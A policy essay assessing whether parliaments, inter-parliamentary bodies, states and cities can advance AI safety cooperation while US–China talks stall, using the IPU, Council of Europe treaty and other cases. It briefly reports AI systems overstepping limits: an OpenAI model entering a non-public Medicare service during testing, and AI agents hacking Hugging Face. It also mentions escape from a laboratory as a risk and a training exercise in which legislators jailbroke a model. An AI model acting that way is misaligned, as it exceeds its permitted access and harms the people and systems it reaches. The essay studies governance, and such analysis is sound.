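# Parliaments, states and cities as channels for AI safety cooperation when diplomacy between governments stalls

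## What stalled, and how to tell whether another channel worked

International cooperation on AI safety covers the agreements, rules and contacts through which countries try to prevent accidents with advanced AI systems and deliberate misuse of them. Most of it runs through executive diplomacy, meaning negotiation between national governments by presidents, ministers and their officials. Inter-parliamentary bodies, which are standing organisations of parliaments or legislators from several countries, have also attempted it, as have subnational governments (states, provinces, regions and cities). Individual lawmakers take part too, by visiting each other, writing letters and sponsoring similar bills.

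These channels draw most interest when executive diplomacy stalls. Between the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI laboratories, it produced almost nothing on AI between November 2024 and May 2026, and it has moved slowly since. Whether a parliament, a state or a city can make up for that depends on two things that people often confuse: whether its efforts led to a binding rule, and whether that rule would have come about without them.

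### Why one country's rules may not be enough

An AI accident in one country can do damage in another. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model from the American company OpenAI entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Containment rules for laboratories in Australia would presumably not have applied to this test.

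Competition is the other half of the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when either of two rival countries tests carefully before release, both become 2 points safer, but the one that tests loses 3 points of its lead. A country that tests alone ends up at 2 − 3 = −1, while its rival gets 2. If both test, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If neither does, each gets 0. Each country is better off skipping the tests whatever the other does, yet both would prefer joint testing to none. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is an agreement that each side can check. The argument fails if a country's caution mostly protects itself. If testing made the careful country 4 points safer, it would have enough reason to test alone.

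Governments could also misread an incident, because a model that escapes from a laboratory and breaks into a foreign network looks much like an attack by the laboratory's government. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond to one.

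At a summit in November 2026, President Donald Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). After AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who negotiates with China, blamed OpenAI's management and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, as Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports. Holding companies responsible at home is reasonable for laboratories that domestic courts can reach. But it does little about laboratories in rival countries, and governments are reluctant to restrain their own laboratories because of those rivals.

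### Official talks between the United States and China

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to both governments, the Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second session under Biden. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was soft law, a term for declarations, guidelines and pledges that state norms but can't be enforced in court.

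Official talks between the United States and China about AI risk then lapsed, although the two governments kept speaking about other matters. Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, and trade negotiations continued. About 18 months passed between the Lima statement and the two presidents' next agreement on AI, and a little over 28 months between the Geneva session and the next one. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for that autumn as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, which had taken office in January 2025. Diplomacy among larger groups of countries was also in difficulty. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed.

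At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese and US presidents agreed to restart the intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from a university research centre in Beijing, records this as an agreement to launch a dialogue. Before the summit, researchers at a Shanghai university had asked in Fudan CGAIG's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) whether the leaders could get beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. The May agreement at least set up a process for talks.

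The first session took place in New York on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Their earlier dialogue in Geneva was held outside that mechanism. Discussing AI risk in the same forum as tariffs gives the subject a regular calendar, but it also gives either side something to withhold when a trade dispute worsens. According to Now Finance, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents, and that he hoped for protocols on the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors.

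Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Both governments then announced the dialogue and an incident channel, through which each would warn the other of a serious AI accident or misuse. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their announcements, which match almost sentence for sentence, with two differences. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026", and the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the State Council wrote "AI". Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that would greatly exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, but the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so its "superintelligence dialogue" is not a negotiation about whether anyone should build AI that capable. When asked on 28 September whether the dialogue could serve as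 the framework for global AI governance, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted the United Nations to remain the leading channel, according to Xinhua's *Китай рассчитывает поддерживать коммуникацию с США через межправительственный диалог по ИИ* (2026).

The American side had fairly specific expectations for November. In a speech on the 10th, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary mentioned neither, as EconoTimes noted a week later. By then the governments had not announced a separate date for the round or said who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

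It is unclear whether officials ever held the November round as a separate session. The two presidents did meet, in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That would go further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how much further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of major military operations, a much smaller class. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but EconoTimes found that the ministry's account included no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese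 access to advanced AI chips. The presidents were due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Whether diplomacy had "stalled" depends on the date. US–China talks on AI were stalled from November 2024 to May 2026, but by the autumn of 2026 they were active, though arguably thin. A state law from 2025 may therefore have filled a gap between the two governments, whereas a lawmakers' visit in October 2026 took place while an official channel was open.

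### What legislators, states and cities can and cannot do

Even a working incident channel would leave much of the problem unaddressed. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin column on what the two governments should discuss next, Gilad Abiri points out that such a channel comes into use only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to turn to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. National and state legislatures can set such requirements by law without waiting for a summit, at least for companies within their jurisdiction. A company that sells in many places may then find it cheaper to follow the strictest law everywhere than to run several versions of a product.

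Cities usually have narrower lawmaking powers, but they can set conditions on what they buy. A city that buys software to sort benefit claims can require test results in the contract and sue if the supplier fails to provide them. Many legislative committees can summon company executives and officials to give evidence, sometimes under oath, which puts on the public record information that a negotiator could only request. Legislators can also keep contacts open while governments are not speaking, by travelling, receiving visitors or writing letters, as House Democrats did in September 2026. They can talk more freely because nothing they say commits their government, though their counterparts may discount what they hear for the same reason.

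These bodies face severe limits. None of them can conclude a treaty on its country's behalf, and the US Constitution expressly forbids states to make one. A state or city can usually sign no more than a memorandum of understanding with a foreign partner, a written statement of intended cooperation that is usually not legally binding. These bodies also cannot command intelligence agencies, so they have few means of checking what a foreign laboratory is doing, and they could not run an incident channel like the one Trump and Xi agreed. A national government may also undo their work. In the United States, Congress can override state law with federal law (pre-emption).

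Most inter-parliamentary bodies cannot legislate. Their members vote on a text and then have to persuade their own parliaments to act on it.

### How a rule spreads

A rule that binds one state or city does little for international safety unless others adopt it. Political scientists call the spread of a rule from one jurisdiction to another "policy diffusion", and it can happen through copying, learning, competition or pressure. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tested all four mechanisms on antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, and found evidence for each.

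In learning, a government looks at what a policy did elsewhere and adopts it because it worked. Volden found in 2006 that US states tended to copy features of children's health insurance programmes from states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. In copying, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, a government adopts a policy without evaluating its effects. A small town might ban smoking in restaurants because the nearest big city has done so and the council wants to resemble it. In competition, the motive is financial. When residents drive across the state line to buy lottery tickets, their own state has a reason to start a lottery. Pressure comes from a government with some power over another. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold part of the federal highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and within four years every state had complied.

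The timing of similar laws can help show which mechanism spread them. Learning takes time because governments have to wait for an earlier law's results, and laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are so new that few have any. If one state passes such a law and another passes a nearly identical one within months, imitation or competition is a likelier explanation than learning. Shipan and Volden also found that the effect of imitation faded sooner than the effects of the other mechanisms, so a burst of similar laws in one year is weak evidence that more will follow.

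### Five levels of effect

"Success" can mean anything from a press release to a fine, so the cases need a common scale.

| Level of effect | What counts | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement | A declaration, guideline or pledge that no court can enforce | The published text |
| 2. Formal proposal | A bill, draft treaty or motion before a body with the power to adopt it | The record of its introduction |
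| 3. Binding rule | A law, treaty or contract term that someone can be legally compelled to follow | The statute book, the treaty, the contract |
| 4. Compliance or enforcement | A company or agency changes its conduct to meet the rule, or an authority penalises a breach | Company filings, audits, court and agency decisions |
| 5. Adoption by another government | A second jurisdiction takes the rule over | The second text and the record of its drafting |

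Everything the United States and China have publicly agreed to on AI, from Lima to Shenzhen, is at level 1. The scale measures legal force and reach, so a reader has to judge the value of the content separately. A hotline that officials answer at any hour may prevent more harm than a statute that companies satisfy with paperwork. Cases do not always move through the levels in order. A second state can adopt a law before anyone has enforced it in the first, and a legislature can postpone or repeal a law before any company has had to obey it.

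### Three causal checks

Finding a high level of effect doesn't establish who caused it. Parliaments, networks and campaigners all have reason to claim credit, and two places can adopt the same rule because the same scandal or lobbyist reached both.

The easiest check is whether the channel acted before the drafters settled the text, which often happens months before the vote. If it acted later, it did not shape the text, though it may still have helped to win the votes.

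The next step is to look for a trace of the channel, either matching text or credit from the decision-makers. Matching unusual wording is much stronger evidence than matching common phrases such as "human oversight", which drafters can pick up anywhere. The announcements from Washington and Beijing in September 2026 clearly show a trace, because two governments do not independently write the same sentences in the same order. Credit is weaker evidence because politicians thank their hosts out of courtesy. A remark in a committee report therefore counts for more than one in a speech at the channel's own conference.

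The hardest thing to check is whether decision-makers would have made the same decision anyway. Nobody can observe this directly, but one can ask whether they had already announced the plan, whether some other event would have pushed them to it, and what similar places did without the channel.

In an invented case, twenty port cities belong to a network called the Harbour League. In March the League publishes a model contract clause requiring anyone who sells a city an AI system for running cranes to report malfunctions within 60 hours. In May the staff of one member, Port Alder, draft a purchasing rule with the same deadline, and the council adopts it in September. The next year the city fines a supplier for reporting late. The League's clause is a level 1 result, the draft put to the council is level 2, the adopted rule is level 3, and the fine is level 4.

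The timing fits, since March comes before May. The trace is also strong, because sixty hours is an unusual figure, the national cybersecurity law in this imaginary country says 72, and the council's committee report cites the League. But a crane accident had been in every newspaper in February, and it might have prompted the rule without the League. Within a year, 9 of the League's 20 members adopted reporting rules, as did 6 of 20 similar ports outside it. If the accident alone would have led about 6 ports in each group to adopt rules, the League accounts for roughly 3 of its members' 9. That estimate is uncertain. Ports that join a safety network were probably more willing to adopt such rules to begin with, which would make the League look too effective, while outsiders may have copied members, which would make it look less effective than it was. With only 20 ports in each group, a gap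 of 3 could also be chance.

It is fair to conclude that Port Alder's 60-hour deadline came from the League, but it is unclear whether the League led Port Alder to adopt a rule.

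## The Inter-Parliamentary Union and other assemblies of legislators

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), founded in 1889 and based in Geneva, is the largest inter-parliamentary body. Its members are national parliaments, which send delegations of legislators to an Assembly about twice a year. Governments have no vote there, so the IPU is an obvious candidate for a channel that still works when diplomacy between governments stalls. In April 2026, a month before the United States and China agreed to restart their talks on AI, the IPU's then president, Tulia Ackson, argued in Istanbul that parliaments could keep a dialogue going even when formal channels were under strain, according to the published proceedings (IPU, 2026).

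Between March 2024 and April 2026, legislators meeting under the IPU's auspices adopted four texts on AI, all at level 1. Any effect above level 1 would have to appear in those legislators' own parliaments.

### How members adopt a text

An IPU resolution usually starts in a standing committee, where members called rapporteurs write a draft. Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania were the rapporteurs for the October 2024 resolution on AI and democracy. The committee finalizes the draft and sends it to the full Assembly. The October 2024 Assembly brought together hundreds of legislators from about 130 countries, according to the IPU's *Global parliamentary community recommits to multilateralism for peace* (2024). The Assembly tries to adopt resolutions by consensus, and delegations that disagree can record their objections in a footnote.

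These assemblies produce soft law, because a few legislators can't commit the parliament that sent them. Drafters therefore use verbs such as "urges", "invites" and "calls upon".

### Who belongs

According to the IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, the web page for a 2026 webinar, 184 of the world's 189 national parliaments belong to the IPU. China's National People's Congress is a member. The US Congress has not been a member since the late 1990s, and neither is Taiwan's legislature, in line with the island's exclusion from most international bodies.

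The IPU therefore cannot bring Chinese and American legislators together as fellow members. Individual members of Congress can speak at its events, but Congress has no vote on IPU resolutions.

The IPU's reach in China is limited too. Government agencies jointly issued China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, as an administrative measure, according to the IPU's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a running list of what parliaments do about AI. A Chinese delegate who came home from an Assembly convinced that stricter rules were needed would still have to persuade the officials who write them. The IPU is better placed to connect countries that buy and regulate AI without building frontier models. Their laws can matter to developers that want to sell there, but they don't address the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

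### The two resolutions of 2024

In March 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. According to the IPU (2024), legislators from more than 140 countries approved it. The IPU's *Addressing the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapon systems* (2024) describes the resolution as "adopted by consensus" in its heading, but a footnote records that India, Iran and Russia opposed the entire text. The footnote also lists reservations from China and Lithuania about the entire text, from Britain about several paragraphs, and from France about the term "autonomous weapon systems". The US Congress had no vote, so none of the legislatures of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed the resolution in full.

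The resolution's main request also depended on diplomacy between governments. Members urged parliaments to pass comprehensive laws on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those that work without human control, but only after international agreement on what counts as such a weapon and what "meaningful human control" means. Governments had been discussing both questions at the United Nations for years. Even with this condition, Canada's delegation objected that the paragraph containing this request was too prescriptive for national governments.

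The October 2024 resolution passed more easily, and the IPU later described the vote as unanimous. The draft that went to the Assembly, the IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024), contains 25 requests, mostly about bias, disinformation, deepfake sexual images, privacy, jobs and training for legislators. It also states that any initiative to regulate AI should recognise national sovereignty. It does not mention testing before release, biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems. The closest it comes is a call for cooperation to maximise AI's benefits "while mitigating risks to humanity". One paragraph, relevant to the rivalry between the great powers, urges parliaments to oppose the "decoupling" of data sets and AI models, meaning their separation into closed national systems.

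Agreement was evidently easier on subjects that threatened no government's military plans. Keeping to them was a reasonable way to build a common position among so many parliaments, but it meant the October resolution offered little on the risks that Chinese and American officials were discussing.

### Kuala Lumpur and Istanbul

The IPU followed up with a three-hour session on the October resolution in April 2025 and a conference in Kuala Lumpur that November, organised with Malaysia's parliament, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Participants adopted the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025) in the name of more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries. Tonga's representatives were both staff, a deputy clerk and an ICT officer, according to its Legislative Assembly. The Declaration therefore has less formal standing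 than a resolution of the IPU Assembly, where parliaments take part as members.

The IPU's press release *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025) highlights a call for global red lines, meaning things that nobody may build AI to do or use it for. In the Declaration itself, the participants wrote that they wanted governments, companies and others to agree rapidly on safety measures and on red lines "that this technology cannot be allowed to cross", but they did not name any specific red lines.

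The red lines are also absent from the Declaration's 13 recommendations. Six of these concern parliaments' own skills, tools and exchanges, including a shared AI platform for casework and drafting. The others cover topics such as codes of conduct for political parties, public dialogues, reviews of existing law and inquiries into gender bias. Recommendation 6, that parliaments set up or strengthen bodies to scrutinise how AI is developed and used, comes closest to AI safety, but none of the 13 requires a legislature to restrict frontier models.

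According to the Kenyan delegation's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026), participants noted broad agreement during discussions on prohibiting autonomous weapons, unrestricted biometric surveillance, deepfake impersonation and AI designed to exploit human vulnerabilities. The final text included none of these prohibitions. Participants also criticised governments' lack of plans for a large AI crisis.

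The IPU took a still smaller step on 18 April 2026 in Istanbul, when its Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights adopted a one-page motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026). In it, the committee asks member parliaments to take steps towards the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, nominate people for exchanges, join international talks on AI and improve their own expertise. Only the committee adopted the motion, and the proceedings list it separately from the Assembly's resolutions. The motion does not mention red lines or extreme risks.

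### The turn to extreme risks

In June 2023 the IPU (2023) published an opinion piece whose writer asked whether to ban AI because the risks, "however improbably, could be catastrophic", but preferred public education, data rules and shared guidelines. Much of the IPU's practical work since then has dealt with the use of AI inside parliaments. For example, its *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* explains how to introduce the technology gradually for research, administration and contact with the public. At Kuala Lumpur the IPU added a framework that parliaments can use to grade their own progress.

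By early 2026 the IPU's leaders were writing about AI more as a problem of who holds power. In *AI is a question of power*, Martin Chungong, then the Secretary General, used the AI summit in New Delhi to argue that a small group of wealthy countries and technology companies could no longer conduct the debate alone. In a summit speech, the IPU complained that international AI governance was "short on binding commitments" and offered parliaments as a way to hold governments to their promises.

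The IPU began treating catastrophic risk as a separate subject in the autumn of 2026, when it promoted an issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence*, on how parliaments should address extreme risks, and held a webinar on the same theme. The organisers named four dangers: cyberattacks, including on nuclear command and control; biological or chemical weapons in the hands of non-experts; manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy; and loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. The introduction to AI on the IPU's website, *Artificial intelligence*, now includes "potential extinction-level events" among the risks.

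The webinar's speakers included Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on oversight of advanced AI, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. Legislators from Canada and Romania and a former legislator from Costa Rica also spoke. The IPU listed no speaker from China, although China's legislature is a member and the US Congress is not. Trahan was already sponsoring her bill, so the webinar cannot have prompted it.

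The IPU's emphasis has changed, but mainly in what its staff write and whom they invite. The members' own texts have not changed in the same way. The Kuala Lumpur Declaration of 2025 included red lines, but the Istanbul motion five months later did not. The gravest warning in any of the four texts is in the oldest, in which members feared that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. The IPU also continues its older work, and in November 2026 it published another large report on how parliaments use digital technology.

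The push towards red lines probably came from outside the IPU. In September 2025 campaigners launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly, asking for categorical prohibitions and a binding international agreement. The Kuala Lumpur participants used the phrase two months later, and the webinar's organisers cited the campaign by name. The shared wording does not prove a link, because "red lines" is a common expression, but the IPU's 2024 resolutions do not use it.

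### Who reported back

The participants at Kuala Lumpur asked all parliaments to send a progress update by 1 June 2026 and the organisers to publish a status report by 1 August. The organisers do not appear to have published one, so the number of parliaments that replied is unknown.

The three international organisers had chances to give a figure. From 6 to 10 July, five weeks after the deadline, they ran a series of events in Geneva around the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) described the Declaration and quoted an official on its importance, but did not mention any updates. The IPU (2026) gave national examples instead: Jordan tracks progress against its AI strategy, Romania has proposed a parliamentary committee on AI, and Britain relies on its existing committees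 and advisers. UNDP's *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 October, came closest to the promised status report. It covers parliaments' priorities, early actions and needs, but UNDP issued it as a guidance note.

Unpublished replies may exist, but there was no penalty for not replying. Without published replies, nobody outside the organisations can tell which legislatures acted because of the Declaration.

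### What the tracker counts

The IPU's tracker recorded "parliamentary actions" on AI in 57 countries in November 2025 and in 68 by 25 May 2026. An action can be a law, a report, an inquiry, a working group or a policy discussion, and each country counts once, whichever of these its parliament has undertaken. South Korea's entry describes a national AI law that consolidated 19 bills. Singapore's lists questions that members put to ministers, after a statement that its parliament has held no comprehensive legislative discussion of AI. Switzerland's includes an exhibition on art and AI at a parliamentary open day.

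The rise from 57 to 68 is also hard to interpret. In April 2026 the IPU (2025) listed El Salvador among the parliaments added or updated that month, but the only action in El Salvador's entry is a law from February 2025. Some of the increase may therefore come from staff recording earlier actions late.

Even a perfect count of parliaments' work on AI would not show what caused it. The US Congress has a long entry in the IPU's tracker although it is not a member. Germany's parliament opened an inquiry into AI in 2018, and Peru passed an AI law in July 2023, well before either IPU resolution. Ireland and Brazil set up AI committees in May 2025 and Malta approved one that July, all before the Kuala Lumpur meeting, so Romania's proposed committee may not be a result of the Declaration even though it matches Recommendation 6. Where the IPU attributes influence, in a general note and several national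 entries, it usually credits the EU. It describes the EU's AI Act as an influence on legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye and as the inspiration for Brazil's main AI bill.

### Kenya and Wales after the conference

Kenya sent Senator Enoch Wambua, National Assembly member Robert Basil Ngui and two parliamentary staff. At the conference, Wambua spoke mostly about AI as a tool for legislators, such as software that summarises committee reports, but he also warned that lawmaking was falling behind the technology. The delegation submitted its report, which reproduces the whole Declaration, in February 2026. At the end of the report, the delegation asks the houses of parliament to note it and to implement the conference's recommendations, without mentioning a particular bill or inquiry.

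In the same month, Kenya's Senate began debating an Artificial Intelligence Bill, so Kenya had reached level 2, a formal proposal. The bill would create a regulator, sort AI systems by risk and require transparency. The timing alone might suggest that the delegates had brought the idea home.

There is no sign that the conference caused Kenya's AI bill or shaped its text. An AI law was already on Kenya's agenda in June 2025, five months before the conference, when the National Assembly adopted a motion calling for rules on AI. The Declaration contains no scheme for classifying systems by risk and no model for a regulator. Speakers in Kuala Lumpur did recommend "risk-based" regulation, according to the Parliament of Kenya, but bills in several other countries had already used that approach. Two months would also have been a short time to draft such a law from scratch. The conference may have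 given some senators more confidence in the bill.

Influence is easier to trace in the Welsh case, though here it was the delegates who influenced the Declaration. Hannah Blythyn and Adam Price, representing the Welsh Parliament, asked for a recommendation on a shared AI platform for parliaments. They write in their *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future* that it was missing from the original draft and that the drafters added it late, as Recommendation 13. This is the delegates' account of their own success, but it is specific enough to be credible. They also returned with plans that included assessing the Welsh Parliament against the IPU's new framework and scrutinising AI in public services more closely. So a small legislature did change an international text through the IPU, but the change was a promise to cooperate on software for legislators, which has little to do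 with the safety of frontier models.

### Other assemblies of legislators

The IPU's closest partner on AI is the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA), which dates from 1911 and connects 180 legislatures. Unlike the IPU, whose members are national parliaments, the CPA also includes state and provincial legislatures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a Parliamentary Group on AI for individual legislators and officials, which it calls the first international network of legislators dedicated to AI policy. The group dates from 2020, and the OECD re-established it in 2026. The BRICS countries, a bloc of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, also hold a parliamentary forum. At its June 2025 meeting in Brazil, legislators adopted a joint declaration asking parliaments to help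 set legal frameworks for transparent and ethical AI.

| Body | Who takes part | Output on AI | Level of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPU | 184 national parliaments, including China's but not the US Congress | Resolutions, the Kuala Lumpur Declaration, a committee motion, a tracker | 1 |
| CPA | 180 national and subnational legislatures of the Commonwealth, so neither China's nor the US Congress | Training and events; co-organiser of the Kuala Lumpur conference | 1 |
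| BRICS Parliamentary Forum | Parliaments of the BRICS countries, including China's | Joint declaration of 2025 | 1 |
| OECD Parliamentary Group on AI | Individual legislators and officials; the US belongs to the OECD and China does not | Exchange of legislative approaches | None: a forum for discussion |

None of the four has both Congress and the National People's Congress as members. The BRICS forum has the advantage of bringing together legislators from China, India and Russia, whose delegations all objected to the IPU's text on autonomous weapons. But the forum's declaration is as general as the IPU's, and emphasizes fairness and mutual respect between countries.

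### The case for training and shared wording

Defenders of these bodies can answer that binding rules are the wrong standard for judging them. Legislators have to understand AI before they can regulate it, and many parliaments cannot afford their own experts. On this view, a conference is worth its cost because it teaches legislators about AI and gives them wording they can use at home.

Parliaments clearly need training. When the organisers polled participants in Kuala Lumpur, none said their parliament had reached the top grades of the IPU's framework, and most placed theirs at an early stage. In one practical exercise, participants got an AI model to bypass its safeguards and reveal hidden instructions or produce harmful output. Blythyn and Price thought this experience essential for anyone overseeing such systems. Delegates also shared some of what they learned with colleagues at home.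 Kenya's delegates told both houses of their parliament that countries have no accepted definition of an "AI incident" and no common procedure for reporting one, which is also a problem for the incident channel between Washington and Beijing.

This is evidence that people heard useful things. It is harder to know whether they legislated better afterwards, because nobody seems to have compared legislatures that attended with similar ones that did not. One session, on gender and AI, did produce promises that outsiders could check. Participants promised to question a minister about safeguards against bias within three months, and to start or support a committee inquiry within twelve. The second deadline passed at the end of November 2026.

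The evidence for shared wording is weaker. According to Blythyn and Price, the conclusions of the session on lawmaking reappear almost word for word in Recommendations 6 to 8, but this shows only that the discussion shaped the Declaration, which is still several steps from a statute. Drafting an AI law requires definitions, thresholds, duties and penalties, and neither the Declaration nor the October 2024 resolution supplies them. The resolution on autonomous weapons does cite a definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Legislators who wanted a model for a general AI law have tended to turn to the EU's AI Act, which was written as binding law.

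## The Council of Europe's assembly and the first AI treaty

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. National parliaments send some of their own members to its Parliamentary Assembly, as they do to the IPU. No treaty has followed the IPU's resolutions on AI, but the Council of Europe writes treaties regularly. In September 2024 it opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence.

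Only the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, can open a treaty. The Assembly can recommend that the ministers start work on one, and it later gives an opinion on the finished draft. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* calls this opinion an indispensable step in the procedure, but the ministers do not have to follow it. The Framework Convention was therefore negotiated by governments, with legislators advising.

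### The call for a treaty

In April 2017 the Assembly recommended guidelines on AI and human rights, though not a treaty. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews about the negotiations, reports that the ministers declared AI a priority in July 2019. That September they set up an expert committee to advise on whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain.

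The Assembly called for a treaty 13 months later. In *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted on 22 October, its members asked the ministers to support a "legally binding instrument governing artificial intelligence, possibly in the form of a convention". They wanted it to cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, apply to everyone involved and include ways to ensure compliance. They also welcomed the work of the expert committee, so they knew they were joining a process already under way.

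In December 2020 the experts published a feasibility study in favour of a new binding convention. Most participants in a public consultation the next year agreed, and the ministers then created a second committee to negotiate the text. The committee first met in April 2022.

The Assembly's call came early enough to influence these decisions. The Explanatory Report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty lists the Assembly's 2020 texts among the documents the drafters took into account, along with the OECD's 2019 AI principles, a UNESCO recommendation and the EU's AI Act. But the Assembly's principles (transparency, fairness, human responsibility, safety and privacy) overlap so much with those in the other documents that nobody can tell which source the drafters took them from. The treaty's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD.

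The ministers would probably have ordered a treaty anyway, since their own experts were already studying one and went on to recommend it. The Assembly's most likely contribution was political support for a binding treaty while the experts were still weighing one against non-binding rules. That support may have mattered, because many governments need their parliament's approval to ratify a treaty, but its effect is hard to measure.

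### Inside and outside the drafting group

Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of parliament, represented the Assembly at several of the negotiating committee's plenary meetings, where she could comment and propose wording. But a smaller drafting group, open only to potential parties to the treaty, met before each plenary. Ævarsdóttir (2024) complains in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this group settled some of the final compromises, particularly on the treaty's scope, at the last moment, leaving the plenary no time for meaningful debate.

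In Hoxtell's account, the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks and disagreed most sharply about private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and to let governments exempt them. The Biden administration, which had no general AI law to rely on at home, would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American position, which largely prevailed.

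The final text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to apply the treaty to public authorities and their contractors. Parties must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies, but each party declares whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main obligations or by "other appropriate measures". According to the Explanatory Report, those measures can be voluntary.

The two sides swapped roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI, partly so that a government like China's could not join without accepting limits on those uses. The EU's member states, which were keeping national security out of their own AI Act, did not authorize the Commission to agree, and the Americans gave way. The Assembly lost on the two questions it cared about most, even though it had a powerful ally on each.

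### The Assembly's eleven amendments

The ministers sent the finished draft to the Assembly on 20 March 2024 and asked for an opinion as soon as possible. Members approved the draft on 18 April by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. Their opinion, the Parliamentary Assembly's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), proposed eleven amendments. That formal proposal put the Assembly at level 2.

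The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May. None of the eleven amendments is in it.

| Subject | The Assembly's request | The final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Parties may restrict the treaty's application if this is "necessary" to protect security and they respect international law | Parties need not apply the treaty to activities "related to" national security, on the understanding that these respect international law |
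| National defence | Delete the separate exemption | Exemption kept |
| Bans | Parties create mechanisms to ban, suspend or limit uses incompatible with human rights | Parties assess whether they need a ban or other measures |
| Whistle-blowers | Parties protect them | No provision |
| Oversight bodies | Power to investigate and to act on complaints | "Necessary powers", not specified |
| Parliaments | National parliaments and the Assembly take part in reviewing implementation | No provision |

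The other requests concerned elections, health, the environment, and judicial or other human review of decisions. In the Explanatory Report, the drafters mention "free and fair elections" as something governments may wish to protect, but the phrase is too common to count as evidence of the Assembly's influence.

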